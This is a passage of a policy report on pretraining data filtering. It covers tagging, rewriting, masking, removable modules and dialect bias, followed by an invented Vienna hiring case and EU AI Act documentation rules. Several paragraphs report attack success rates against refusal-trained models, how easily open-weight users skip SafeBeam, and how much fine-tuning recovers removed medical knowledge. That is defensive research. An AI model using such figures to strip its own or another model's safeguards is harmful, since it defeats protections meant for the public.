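A filter that deletes a document also deletes its harmless parts, and often the whole document is harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Deletion can also make a model worse at dialects. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compares a standard model with less toxic versions, including one trained on filtered text, and reports that detoxification widened the performance gap between African American English and White-aligned tweets.

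A developer can keep a harmful document and change what the model learns from it, or continue deleting documents but correct the filter's mistakes.

### Tagging harmful text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a method called conditional training:

1. A toxicity classifier called Detoxify scores every sentence in the corpus.
2. A program puts a marker before each sentence, one kind for acceptable text and another for bad text.
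3. The model trains on all of it, so it learns what sort of sentence follows each marker.
4. When the model is in use, the developer starts its output with the marker for acceptable text.

The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the models' output was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with markers. Deleting the most toxic documents and repeating the rest gave the second-lowest toxicity. After fine-tuning on standard language tasks, the model trained with markers did better than the filtered model and almost as well as the ordinary one. Adding the markers only in the last tenth or the last half of training worked less well.

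Korbak and colleagues measured toxicity with Detoxify, which had also supplied the markers, so their results can't be used to find its mistakes. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found Detoxify biased against African American English expressions. A tagged corpus still contains the dialect, so the model can learn to read it. But if many harmless dialect sentences carry the marker for bad text, the model also learns not to write them. That would matter in a chatbot, though it might not matter much in a tool that only grades essays.

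In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted the same warning marker at 5 percent of positions throughout harmful passages. As the model writes, their search procedure, SafeBeam, keeps several possible continuations, estimates how likely the marker is to come next in each, and drops the half where the marker is most likely. The researchers then trained the models further on harmless maths problems, which often weakens refusals. Afterwards, attacks succeeded about 8 percent of the time against a model that had learned the marker in pretraining, and about 30 percent against one that had learned it only in fine-tuning.

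Anyone running an open-weight model can easily leave out SafeBeam, just as they can leave out steering. The best time to introduce the markers also depends on whether the developer uses SafeBeam. Sam and colleagues found that models using SafeBeam were generally safest when markers and other safety material appeared from the start of pretraining, although these models refused harmless requests slightly more often. With ordinary sampling, training on safe text alone for the first 20 to 60 percent of pretraining usually worked better.

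### Rewriting harmful text

Rewriting replaces the harmful wording that tagging leaves in the corpus. Maini and colleagues gave each web page a harm score from 0 to 5 and left pages that scored 0 unchanged. The language model Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 into formats such as podcasts or classroom lessons that explained why the content was harmful or sensitive. The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a reasoned refusal, and then turned these conversations into articles on why the behaviour is wrong.

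They tested each addition on models with 1.7 billion parameters. All the models had the same safety training, followed by the maths problems.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages that scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education articles | 20.0% |
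| The same, plus warning markers | about 8% |

Filtering alone did slightly worse than no filtering, but this filter was extremely strict, and the five-point difference could be partly chance. Most of the improvement came from the refusals, the articles and the markers. A developer could also add refusals and moral education to a filtered corpus, so the experiment doesn't show that the model needed the rewritten pages. Before training on the maths problems, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so the table measures how well refusals survive further training.

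Rewriting may preserve facts that deletion would lose. In Sam and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with the rewritten material from the start answered 12.7 percent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0 percent for a model trained only on safe text. However, their average scores across seven benchmarks differed by only about a point.

Maini and colleagues print an example that shows how much detail rewriting can remove. The original web page, about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, gives the place and year, describes the three Black victims and explains that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history connected to racism. The printed part of this conversation doesn't mention Duluth, 1920 or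 that the victims were Black. The rewriting model can also introduce errors, which matters under a law that requires data to be as free of errors as possible.

Rewriting can also erase a dialect while keeping a document's content. If Llama turns a post about a fight, written in African American English, into a classroom lesson, the corpus still includes the fight but loses the dialect's grammar. Suppose African American English made up 1 percent of the corpus, and a developer rewrote the documents that C4's blocklist deleted. At the published removal rate of 42 percent for the dialect, its share would fall to 0.58 percent. Deletion would leave a slightly higher share, 0.62 percent, because rewritten documents stay in the corpus as standard English. An audit that counted only deleted documents would miss the loss from rewriting and report a removal rate of zero.

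Maini and colleagues don't report measurements of dialect. They published their rewritten corpus, so other researchers could compare its grammar with that of the original pages.

### Hiding only the harmful words

Often only a sentence or a few words in a document are harmful. In ordinary training, a model reads the text so far and assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Its loss for that token is −log p, so training pushes p up. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, changed the loss for toxic sentences in two ways:

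- **Masking** sets the loss to 0, so the model isn't trained to produce the toxic words.
- **Penalising** sets it to −log(1 − p), so training pushes p down.

In both versions, the toxic words remain in the model's input when it predicts the harmless ones that follow. If a post quotes a threat and then describes how the writer felt, the model has to learn something about what the threat means to predict the rest.

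The researchers took Olmo 1B near the end of its pretraining and replaced about 5 percent of the last 4 billion tokens with Reddit posts that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. Compared with ordinary training on the same posts, both methods made the model less toxic. Probes of its internal activations also distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones more accurately.

Another version of the model was trained on only the harmless sentences from such posts, and it didn't get better at recognizing toxicity. This is close to the control that the 4chan experiment lacked, and it suggests that models learn something from toxic text that they don't learn from informal text. The evidence isn't conclusive, because this version was trained on less than half as much Reddit text.

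The penalised model was about 4 percent worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts than the model trained only on harmless sentences (a perplexity of 17.91 against 17.19), while the masked model did about as well as the latter (17.14). This side effect of penalising matters for dialects because, if the classifier mistakes dialect for abuse, penalising trains the model to avoid the dialect, whereas masking only means the model isn't trained to write those sentences.

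Wang and colleagues also masked names while fine-tuning a model on profiles of invented authors. The model gave a name in 4 percent of its answers, compared with 34 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, but fully correct answers fell from 28 to 21 percent. Masking could stop a model from naming people, but it wouldn't satisfy a duty to remove sensitive data, because the text stays in the corpus.

#### Removing dangerous words

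When text contains hazardous knowledge, the developer doesn't want the model to understand it at all. Rathi and Radford therefore tested removal as well as masking in their experiments on medical text. Removal replaces the medical tokens with a blank marker and leaves the rest of the document in place. Their small classifier scores each token using the words on both sides, because a word like "virus" can refer to an infection or a computer program.

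In the largest model tested, removing parts of documents limited medical ability far more than deleting whole documents. The model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Recovering the lost ability also took nearly nine times as much fine-tuning data. After refusal training, the model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model.

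The method depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of them, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold partly compensated for a poor classifier, but the model then lost more of its other knowledge.

They also report that removing tokens loses less biology knowledge than deleting documents does, for the same loss of medical knowledge. An independent comparison in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) is less favourable to token filtering. In their model with about a billion parameters, token filtering damaged answers to medical questions 2.4 times as much as document filtering did, but it also damaged answers to biology questions 2.3 times as much. At those settings, it removed more knowledge but was not noticeably more selective. Glarou and Jaggi tested only one or two settings per model size, so a fuller comparison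 could still favour token filtering.

Their own method uses the deleted documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical documents that the filter removed. An attacker then needed 20 times as much fine-tuning data as with filtering alone to make the model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. That was still only about 2 million tokens, which is very little if the information is easy to find.

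### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Developers can also let a model learn hazardous knowledge but confine it to parts they can switch off. Shilov and colleagues tested this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other processing units. Text labelled as biology could change only these reserved parts. They switched the reserved parts off for a tenth of the other text, so the model learned to work without them. The remaining text could change any part of the model. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

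The model lost more biology knowledge than one trained without biology articles. It also lost more than a model trained with a stricter filter, which removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well, but it kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. It was about as resistant to retraining as the model trained with the stricter filter. However, it was slightly weaker, as if it had been trained with about 5 percent less computation.

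The main advantage is that this method tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved parts of the model specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those parts too. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine what it learned of Spanish to the reserved parts. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved parts, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 1 million tokens of it. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

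Roland and colleagues built separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. With half the labels missing, their model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that was 60 percent of the way through training. With filtering, the figure was 85 percent. Their method is clearly better, but it still leaves the model with a lot of ability in those subjects.

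A developer can also switch on different modules for different customers. A public chatbot could run without the virology module, while a laboratory that assesses virus strains could use the full model. This would ease the conflict between safety and complete training data described in the previous section. A single training run produced five versions of the model, which would otherwise have required five separate runs.

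The full model still exists, however, so the developer has to protect it from theft and remove the modules before releasing the weights. Roland and colleagues also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. They haven't tested whether the separation survives post-training. The method seems less suited to isolating toxicity, since insults consist mostly of words that the rest of the model needs.

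### Repairing the filter

#### Training the classifier on dialect

A toxicity classifier needs examples of harmless text in a dialect to learn to recognize it. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports that in one common training set, labellers marked as toxic 98 percent of the 4,878 tweets in probable African American English, compared with 80 percent of those in standard English. That leaves only about 100 tweets in the dialect labelled harmless.

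In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that correcting the labels worked better than adjusting the training method. They used GPT-3 to translate supposedly toxic dialect tweets into White-aligned English. If a classifier considered the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too. A classifier trained on the new labels was less biased against the dialect. But the new label is wrong if the translation softens a real insult. Speakers of the dialect would be better judges, though more expensive. Zhou and colleagues tested the classifier on tweets, not as a filter for a pretraining corpus.

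#### Separate thresholds

A developer could instead keep the classifier and use a different threshold for each dialect. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that when the same threshold was applied to both dialects, a toxicity model wrongly flagged African American English more often than standard English at all but the extreme thresholds. Between those extremes, moving a single threshold changes the size of the gap but doesn't close it.

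In the invented example from the start of this report, a threshold of 0.5 deleted 30 of 100 harmless dialect documents and 30 of the other 850 harmless ones. Suppose there are also 5 harmful dialect documents, and the developer raises the threshold to 0.9 for the dialect only:

| Threshold for the dialect | Harmless dialect documents deleted | Harmful dialect documents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 of 100 | 4 of 5 |
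| 0.9 | 4 of 100 | 2 of 5 |

The removal rate for harmless dialect documents falls from 30 to 4 percent, close to the 3.5 percent for other harmless documents. The change saves 26 harmless documents and lets through 2 harmful ones, so it is worthwhile unless keeping a harmful document is more than 13 times as bad as deleting a harmless one. The change seems acceptable if the harmful documents contain ordinary swearing, but not if they contain instructions that could start a pandemic.

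The same score means different things for dialect documents and other documents. Of the 28 dialect documents scoring between 0.5 and 0.9, 2 (7 percent) are harmful, compared with 18 of the 47 other documents in that range (38 percent). Separate thresholds correct for this difference rather than favour dialect documents. One threshold would be right for both groups if the scores were true probabilities.

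#### The need for dialect labels

To apply separate thresholds, the developer has to label the dialect of every document. The usual dialect classifier makes too many mistakes on web pages for this, so a lenient threshold would let in a lot of spam.

The labels also create a legal problem in Europe. African American English suggests that a writer is Black, so a dialect label could count as special category data. A label on an anonymous page may not count as personal data, but one on a forum post with a username could. Article 4a could permit the labels, but only until the developer has corrected the bias. That time limit suits a one-off test on a sample better than a filter that labels billions of documents in every new crawl.

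Retraining the classifier requires far fewer labels. The developer can collect several thousand examples from volunteers who agree to identify their dialect, and the finished filter doesn't need information about who wrote each document. The developer can also set thresholds by type of source, such as forums or interview transcripts. This avoids labelling people, but it corrects the bias only where dialect and source coincide.

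#### Adding or reweighting text

Developers can also compensate for deletion by repeating what remains. If a filter deletes a fraction a of a dialect's documents and a fraction b of everyone else's, the dialect returns to its original share when each of its remaining documents has a weight of

(1 − b) / (1 − a)

With C4's removal rates of 42 and 6.2 percent, this ratio is 0.938 / 0.58, or about 1.6, so the model would train on each remaining document in African American English 1.6 times on average. But repetition can't restore the kinds of text that the filter removed. If mostly lyrics survive, the model trains on more lyrics. Repetition also requires a dialect label for each document.

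Developers can fill such gaps with new text, for instance transcripts of everyday conversation recorded with the speakers' consent. They then know the dialect from the source and don't have to infer it. Collecting enough natural speech to matter in a corpus of trillions of tokens would be expensive, so adding it late in training or in fine-tuning may be more practical.

### How the techniques compare

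Empty cells in the table mean that none of the studies discussed in this section measured the effect.

| Technique | Representation of dialects | Harm recognition | Hazardous knowledge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | | Safe and harmful text easier to separate internally | | Scoring the whole corpus; slower output with SafeBeam |
| Rewriting, with explanations and refusals | | Slightly better internal separation | | Generating about 100 billion tokens |
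| Masking toxic sentences | | Better than ordinary training on the same text | | Scoring each sentence |
| Removing hazardous tokens | | Still separates medical from other text | Reduced more than by deleting documents, in medical tests | Scoring each token; some loss of biology |
| Removable parts | | | Reduced about as much as by filtering, or more when labels are missing | About 5 percent of training computation in one test |
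| Classifier with corrected dialect labels | Less bias on tweets; effect on a corpus untested | | | Relabelling examples |
| Separate thresholds | | | | A dialect label for every document |
| Adding or reweighting text | | | | New text, or dialect labels and repetition |

The column on dialects is almost empty because most of these researchers aimed to make models safer and tested for toxic output, successful attacks or lost knowledge. A developer who chose a technique from their results alone could replace a biased filter with equally biased tags, masks or rewritten pages.

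## A worked case: a hiring system built on a filtered model

The company in this example and all the figures about it are invented. It is based in Vienna and sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Employers in Austria and southern Germany use the tool to fill jobs in warehouses, shops and care homes. Applicants upload a CV and answer a few questions on their phones, such as how they once dealt with an angry customer. For each vacancy, the tool puts 50 applications into a single prompt, a general-purpose model ranks them, and a recruiter sees the top 20. The company rents the model and doesn't train it further. The model's developer filtered the pretraining data for toxicity, quality and hazardous biology.

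### Why the tool is high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a very similar example, a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and gives recruiters a ranked list. The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says national authorities will probably follow them.

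The classification applies even if a recruiter makes the final decision. According to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, such as checking whether a lawyer appears in the official register. Ranking goes well beyond such tasks, and a system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

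Whether Article 10 applies also depends on who uses the tool. If job-seekers used the same model to rank vacancies for themselves, the Commission wouldn't treat the system as high-risk, so Article 10 wouldn't apply, even if the model misread the same people's writing in the same way.

### The applicants and their language

The company first has to find out how its applicants write. It reads a sample of old answers and finds that 55 percent are in standard German, 30 percent contain features of Viennese or another Bavarian dialect, and 15 percent show signs that the writer learned German later in life. Applicants who use dialect rarely write a whole answer in it. Most use a few dialect words and spell some others as they pronounce them.

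EU law prohibits discrimination by ethnic origin, and a tool that ranks people lower for writing like a second-language speaker could indirectly disadvantage some ethnic groups. Viennese dialect is a much weaker sign of ethnic origin, so a tool that misreads it may be inaccurate without discriminating illegally.

### What the company can learn about the filters

The company asks the developer which varieties of German it tested its filters on and what share of each the filters removed. The developer names the three filters and gives overall removal rates for them, but has no figures for individual varieties of German.

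The Act doesn't entitle the company to much more by default. Punzi and colleagues explain that a model's developer must prepare detailed documentation for regulators, including the reasons for its main design choices, but owes its customers only a shorter version. A written agreement can provide for the missing information, but the EU's AI Office hasn't yet published the template contract terms that the Act encourages it to draft.

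Even this limited reply lets the company decide which filters to worry about:

- **The quality filter** is the main concern, because it may have removed informal writing of the kind that applicants produce on their phones.
- **The toxicity filter** may have removed dialect that it mistook for abuse. It may also have removed accounts of abuse, which matter when a care worker describes calming a patient who was shouting insults.
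- **The biology filter** is irrelevant to these jobs, because nobody needs to know how viruses spread to rank warehouse workers. That would change if a hospital used the tool to hire virologists, because the model might not be able to tell which laboratory experience was relevant.

### What earlier studies found

The best-known evidence that language models judge people by dialect comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with tweets in African American English and in standard English. In one version of the test, the paired tweets had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, the researchers then measured which occupations the models associated with each writer.

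The models were less likely to associate writers of African American English with any job. The jobs they associated least with the dialect, such as professor and economist, mostly require a degree. Those they associated most with it included cook, soldier and guard. The strength of the association accounted for 19 percent of the variation in the jobs' prestige. Employers don't hire people on the basis of one tweet, so these results show a tendency but not how much it would affect a real shortlist.

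The bias also appears in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on 350 Wikipedia passages in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, and on standard German versions of the same passages. In one task, the model had to send one writer to a stall hiring psychiatrists and the other to a stall hiring farmworkers. All the models showed bias against dialect writers in such decisions. The effect on the Viennese company's applicants may be smaller. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in texts with more dialect features, and a typical application is much closer to standard German than a Wikipedia article written entirely in Bavarian.

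Ranking applicants against each other can make dialect bias worse. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models favoured the standard English version when they saw each tweet alone, and generally favoured it more when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by 52 percent. Some other Llama models didn't show a consistent increase. The company's tool compares 50 people in one prompt, so a test that scored each answer alone could underestimate its bias.

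None of these studies covers the flagship models of late 2026, so the company has to run its own test.

### The matched test

The company recruits 400 volunteers who speak the dialect. Each answers one application question as they would on their phone. Editors put each answer into standard German, then reword it to make a second standard German version. People who learned German as adults write a fourth version from the same facts. Someone else checks that all four contain the same information. Asking a language model to imitate the dialect would be cheaper, but the result might be closer to a caricature than to an applicant's writing.

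The tool then ranks each version against the same 49 other applications. The reworded version is a control, because any change in wording can affect an applicant's rank.

| Version (invented results) | Shortlisted, of 400 | Lost a place / gained a place | Difference in percentage points | Ratio to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard German | 170 (42.5%) | | | |
| Reworded standard German | 169 (42.3%) | 24 / 23 | −0.3 ± 3.4 | 0.99 |
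| Dialect features | 142 (35.5%) | 50 / 22 | −7.0 ± 4.1 | 0.84 |
| Second-language German | 132 (33.0%) | 52 / 14 | −9.5 ± 3.9 | 0.78 |

Rewording changed the outcome for 47 people, but about as many gained a place as lost one. Dialect changed it for 72 people, and more than twice as many lost a place as gained one.

The margins use only the people whose outcome changed. If L of n people lose a place and G gain one, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference is

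1.96 × √(L + G − (L − G)² / n) / n

For the dialect, this is 1.96 × √(72 − 28² / 400) / 400, or 4.1 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain either minority variety's result.

It is harder to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, propose testing hiring tools against the American four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as initial evidence of discrimination if it is below 80 percent of the majority group's rate. The second-language version fails at 0.78. The dialect version passes at 0.84, even though 28 more people lost a place under it than gained one. Article 10 contains no such threshold, so passing wouldn't show that the difference is acceptable in Europe.

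The company should also consider whether the difference reflects what the job requires. Clear written German matters for writing to customers, but hardly for loading lorries. If the tool ranks second-language speakers lower for both jobs, the employer will find it hard to justify the result for the loading job.

### Does the difference show a data gap?

The ranking test can't show why the model ranks standard German higher. The model may interpret the dialect poorly, perhaps because its training data contained too little of it, or it may interpret the dialect well and still rate the writer lower. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting text in African American English but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers. Training a model on more text in a dialect might therefore help it interpret the dialect without making its ratings fairer.

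Filters could contribute to dialect prejudice even if they removed no text written in dialect. Hofmann and colleagues argue that filtering and training on human feedback suppress open racism but not prejudice that appears only through dialect. They list web pages that mock Black Americans' speech among the examples of where this prejudice comes from. On this account, the harm comes from text that the filters left in the corpus.

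The company can separate the two explanations with two further tests. It first asks the model factual questions about each answer, such as what the applicant did when the customer complained. Then it repeats the ranking with a correct standard German translation attached to each answer in a minority variety. To keep the lengths similar, it also attaches the reworded version to each standard German answer.

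| Invented results | Standard | Dialect | Second-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 96% | 86% | 95% |
| Shortlisting difference, original test | | −7.0 points | −9.5 points |
| Shortlisting difference, translation attached | | −1.5 points | −8.8 points |

The model misread some of the dialect answers, and most of the difference in ranking disappeared when it had a translation, which suggests a gap in what it learned. It interpreted the second-language answers almost as accurately as the standard ones but still ranked them lower, so a lack of second-language text in the training data is a less likely explanation for their ranking.

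Even the dialect result doesn't show that the filters caused the gap. The scarcity of dialect text on the web, the tokenizer or later training could also have caused it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during later training, were on average 4 percent less accurate on texts in African American English. Only the developer could isolate the filters' effect, by training the model with and without them.

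The wording of a job advert can also produce differences. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested six small open-weight models. Adverts with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the models' recommendations for candidates who weren't White. The prompts stated each candidate's race, and in further tests the researchers identified that label as the main cause, so the finding may not apply to dialect. The Viennese company should still repeat its test with several adverts before blaming the training data.

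The company doesn't need to prove who caused a gap before it acts. Even if Article 10 doesn't cover pretraining data, the company needs representative test data and an accurate system.

### Choosing a remedy

The two results call for different remedies. More Viennese text could help the model interpret the dialect, and the company could supply some by fine-tuning on answers from volunteers. There is much less reason to expect more second-language German to change how the model evaluates people whose German it already interprets correctly.

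Training the model to give both versions the same score seems more direct. Kondapally and colleagues tried this with a Llama model. The training reduced the difference for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the results were inconsistent when the model compared tweets side by side. Instructing models to be fair sometimes worked better, but the effect varied with the wording of the instruction and from run to run.

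The company instead changes its own system. The ranking model now scores each applicant separately, and a different model first translates every answer into plain standard German, so the ranking model no longer receives the dialect or second-language errors. The translation model can also misinterpret dialect, so applicants see the translation and can correct it before they apply. The tool withholds the name of the applicant's variety from the ranking model because Bui and colleagues found that naming a dialect increased bias even more than using it.

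The company then repeats the test with 400 new answers, because the fix might work only on the old ones. The dialect difference is now 2.0 points (±3.6) and the second-language difference 2.5 points (±3.7). These results are encouraging, but either difference could still be around 6 points. Halving the margins of error would take about four times as many answers. If the company can't collect that many, it could leave the written answers out of the ranking and let recruiters read them.

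### Recording the reasoning

The company's records should show which part of the system each piece of evidence is about. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts checks by whether they examine the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. It also distinguishes tests, which measure something, from controls, such as documentation and human oversight. The shortlisting test examines the final product, and the factual questions examine the model. For the pretraining data, the company has only its request and the developer's reply, and it should record that it couldn't measure what the filters removed.

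Punzi and colleagues' toolkit for recruitment systems shows how detailed the full file could become. It contains 94 checklist items and 488 questions. For this decision, the most useful records would be:

- the sample of old answers and the assumption that the volunteers write like real applicants
- the exact prompts, the model's version and the full test results
- the reasons for attributing one difference to comprehension and the other to judgement
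- the remedies the company rejected, and why
- the differences that may remain after the retest

The company should repeat the test when the developer updates the model, because an update can change the rankings even if the company's own software stays the same. After launch, the company should monitor whether applicants from particular linguistic backgrounds keep ranking at the bottom.

### The same model in other uses

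With a different intended purpose, the same three filters can matter much more or much less.

| Intended purpose | High-risk? | Dialect text | Accounts of abuse | Infectious disease text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for warehouse, shop and care jobs | Yes | May affect rankings | Occasionally relevant | Irrelevant |
| Ranking applicants for virology jobs | Yes | May affect rankings | Rarely relevant | Needed to judge experience |
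| Prioritising emergency patients | Yes | Needed to understand symptoms | Needed for assaults and threats | Needed |
| Moderating a public forum | Usually not | Needed to avoid false accusations | Essential | Needed for some health posts |

#### Emergency triage

Annex III also covers systems that prioritise emergency patients. The European Commission's examples include a tool that sorts patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment, and a chatbot that rates the urgency of a mental health crisis. A triage tool that counts as a medical device can instead be high-risk under the rules for regulated products, which apply eight months later.

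The biology filter was harmless in the hiring tool, but it could now leave the data incomplete, because a model that lacks ordinary research on infections may miss the significance of a patient's symptoms. The toxicity filter also matters more, because patients may describe an assault or an overdose in blunt language.

The matched test should also change, from counting any lost place in a ranking to mainly counting emergencies that the system fails to recognise. Suppose 500 descriptions of real emergencies exist in both standard German and dialect, and the system misses 10 of the standard versions and 25 of the dialect ones. The difference is 3 percentage points, less than half the dialect difference in the original hiring test. The success rates of 98 and 95 percent give a ratio of 0.97, which would easily pass the four-fifths rule. But the system misses emergencies two and a half times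 as often in dialect, and some of those patients could die.

A system that falls outside the legal boundary can still be dangerous. The Commission's draft excludes a program that only transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords, because it doesn't evaluate or classify the calls. But if the program transcribes a caller's dialect incorrectly, the ambulance could arrive late.

#### Content moderation

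A moderation system depends more on recognizing harm than any of the others do, but it usually isn't high-risk. Annex III gives an exhaustive list of high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, and moderating a public forum isn't on it. A company could therefore build a moderator on a strictly filtered model without meeting Article 10's criteria, even if the model flagged harmless dialect or missed real threats.

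Some related systems are covered because of their effects on people. The Commission's draft treats permanently suspending a platform worker's account much like a dismissal, so a system that bans couriers for abusive messages could be high-risk. A system that helps police assess whether a person reporting threats is likely to become a crime victim could also be high-risk.

Very large online platforms also have duties under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. The European Commission notes that that law's transparency and risk management rules will apply to AI systems built into these platforms' services. Those rules could lead a platform to examine its moderator's mistakes, but they don't make Article 10's criteria apply to the moderator's training data.

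## How regulators and developers could govern the trade-off

The hypothetical company in Vienna could find out how much text the developer's filters removed overall, but not how much of that text was in German dialect. EU law already lets a regulator find out more than a customer can, while the public learns very little. Most proposals for governing filters involve sharing more of this information, but some of it is commercially valuable or would be dangerous to publish.

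### Documentation for regulators and customers

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. SpringLex's *Annex 11*, an online copy of Annex XI of the AI Act, lists what the documentation must contain. The developer must describe how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered its data, and the data's main characteristics. It must also describe its measures for detecting unsuitable sources and, where applicable, its "methods to detect identifiable biases". A separate item covers the main design choices and the reasons for them.

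Together, these items would let the AI Office ask why a developer set a filter's threshold at 0.2 instead of 0.5. But the item on bias covers only methods, so a developer could report that it had tested its toxicity filter on three dialects, leave out the removal rates and still arguably comply. It could also argue that bias detection wasn't "applicable" to its filter. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model poses a systemic risk.

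Annex XII, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, entitles customers to less information. It covers the type and origin of the data and the curation methods, but not bias detection or the reasons for design choices.

*Sufficiently detailed* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024), a proposal from the think tank Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, notes that the documentation for the AI Office isn't meant for the public. The people most likely to notice that a dialect is missing from the training data therefore never see the documentation in full. Confidentiality does have an advantage, because a developer can be franker with a regulator than with its competitors, especially about hazardous text. The AI Office could publish its findings without publishing the files.

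### The public summary of training content

The summary of training content is the document that everyone can read. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain. In one section of the summary, developers give a general description of how they avoid or remove illegal content, for example with keywords or classifiers. The Commission excluded "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model" from this section.

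That exclusion seems to cover quality filters, which often remove the most text. Much of what the other filters remove also falls outside the section, because crude insults and virology papers are usually legal. A developer could therefore complete the section correctly without describing most of the filtering it does.

Other parts of the template cover the data that remains after processing. Developers describe its languages and, if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give, its regional or demographic characteristics. They report its size only in broad ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a filter could delete 99.9 percent of a 9-trillion-token corpus without changing the reported range.

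The European Commission hoped that the summary would help companies building on a model to assess the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination. But it also decided to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", which conflicts with that aim in the case of filters. Warso and colleagues had proposed a template in which developers would explain how their processing might have changed the data, for instance by making one category much rarer than another.

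In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Open Future blamed the weaker final version on industry lobbying and predicted that a company could comply with one sentence about "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". Developers can reply that curation is a large part of what makes one model better than another, but publishing a removal rate for each language would help customers and reveal very little about how to copy the filter.

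The AI Office can check summaries, demand corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission could also add questions about filters to the template without changing the Act.

#### How the published summaries scored

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) divided the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the developer gave a contact address. An evaluator marked each check as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and more important checks counted for more. The checks produced one score for transparency (whether the information was clear and complete) and another for usefulness (whether people could find, understand and act on it).

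The researchers first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. They scored the five documents they could find in January 2026. The last column gives the transparency score for the section on data processing, which covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Data processing section |
|---|---|---|---|
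| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | 100% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | 98.7% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | 100% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | 92.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | 52.0% |

One caveat to Microsoft's result is that the company hadn't labelled the document as a public summary. The researchers included it because its structure closely matched the template.

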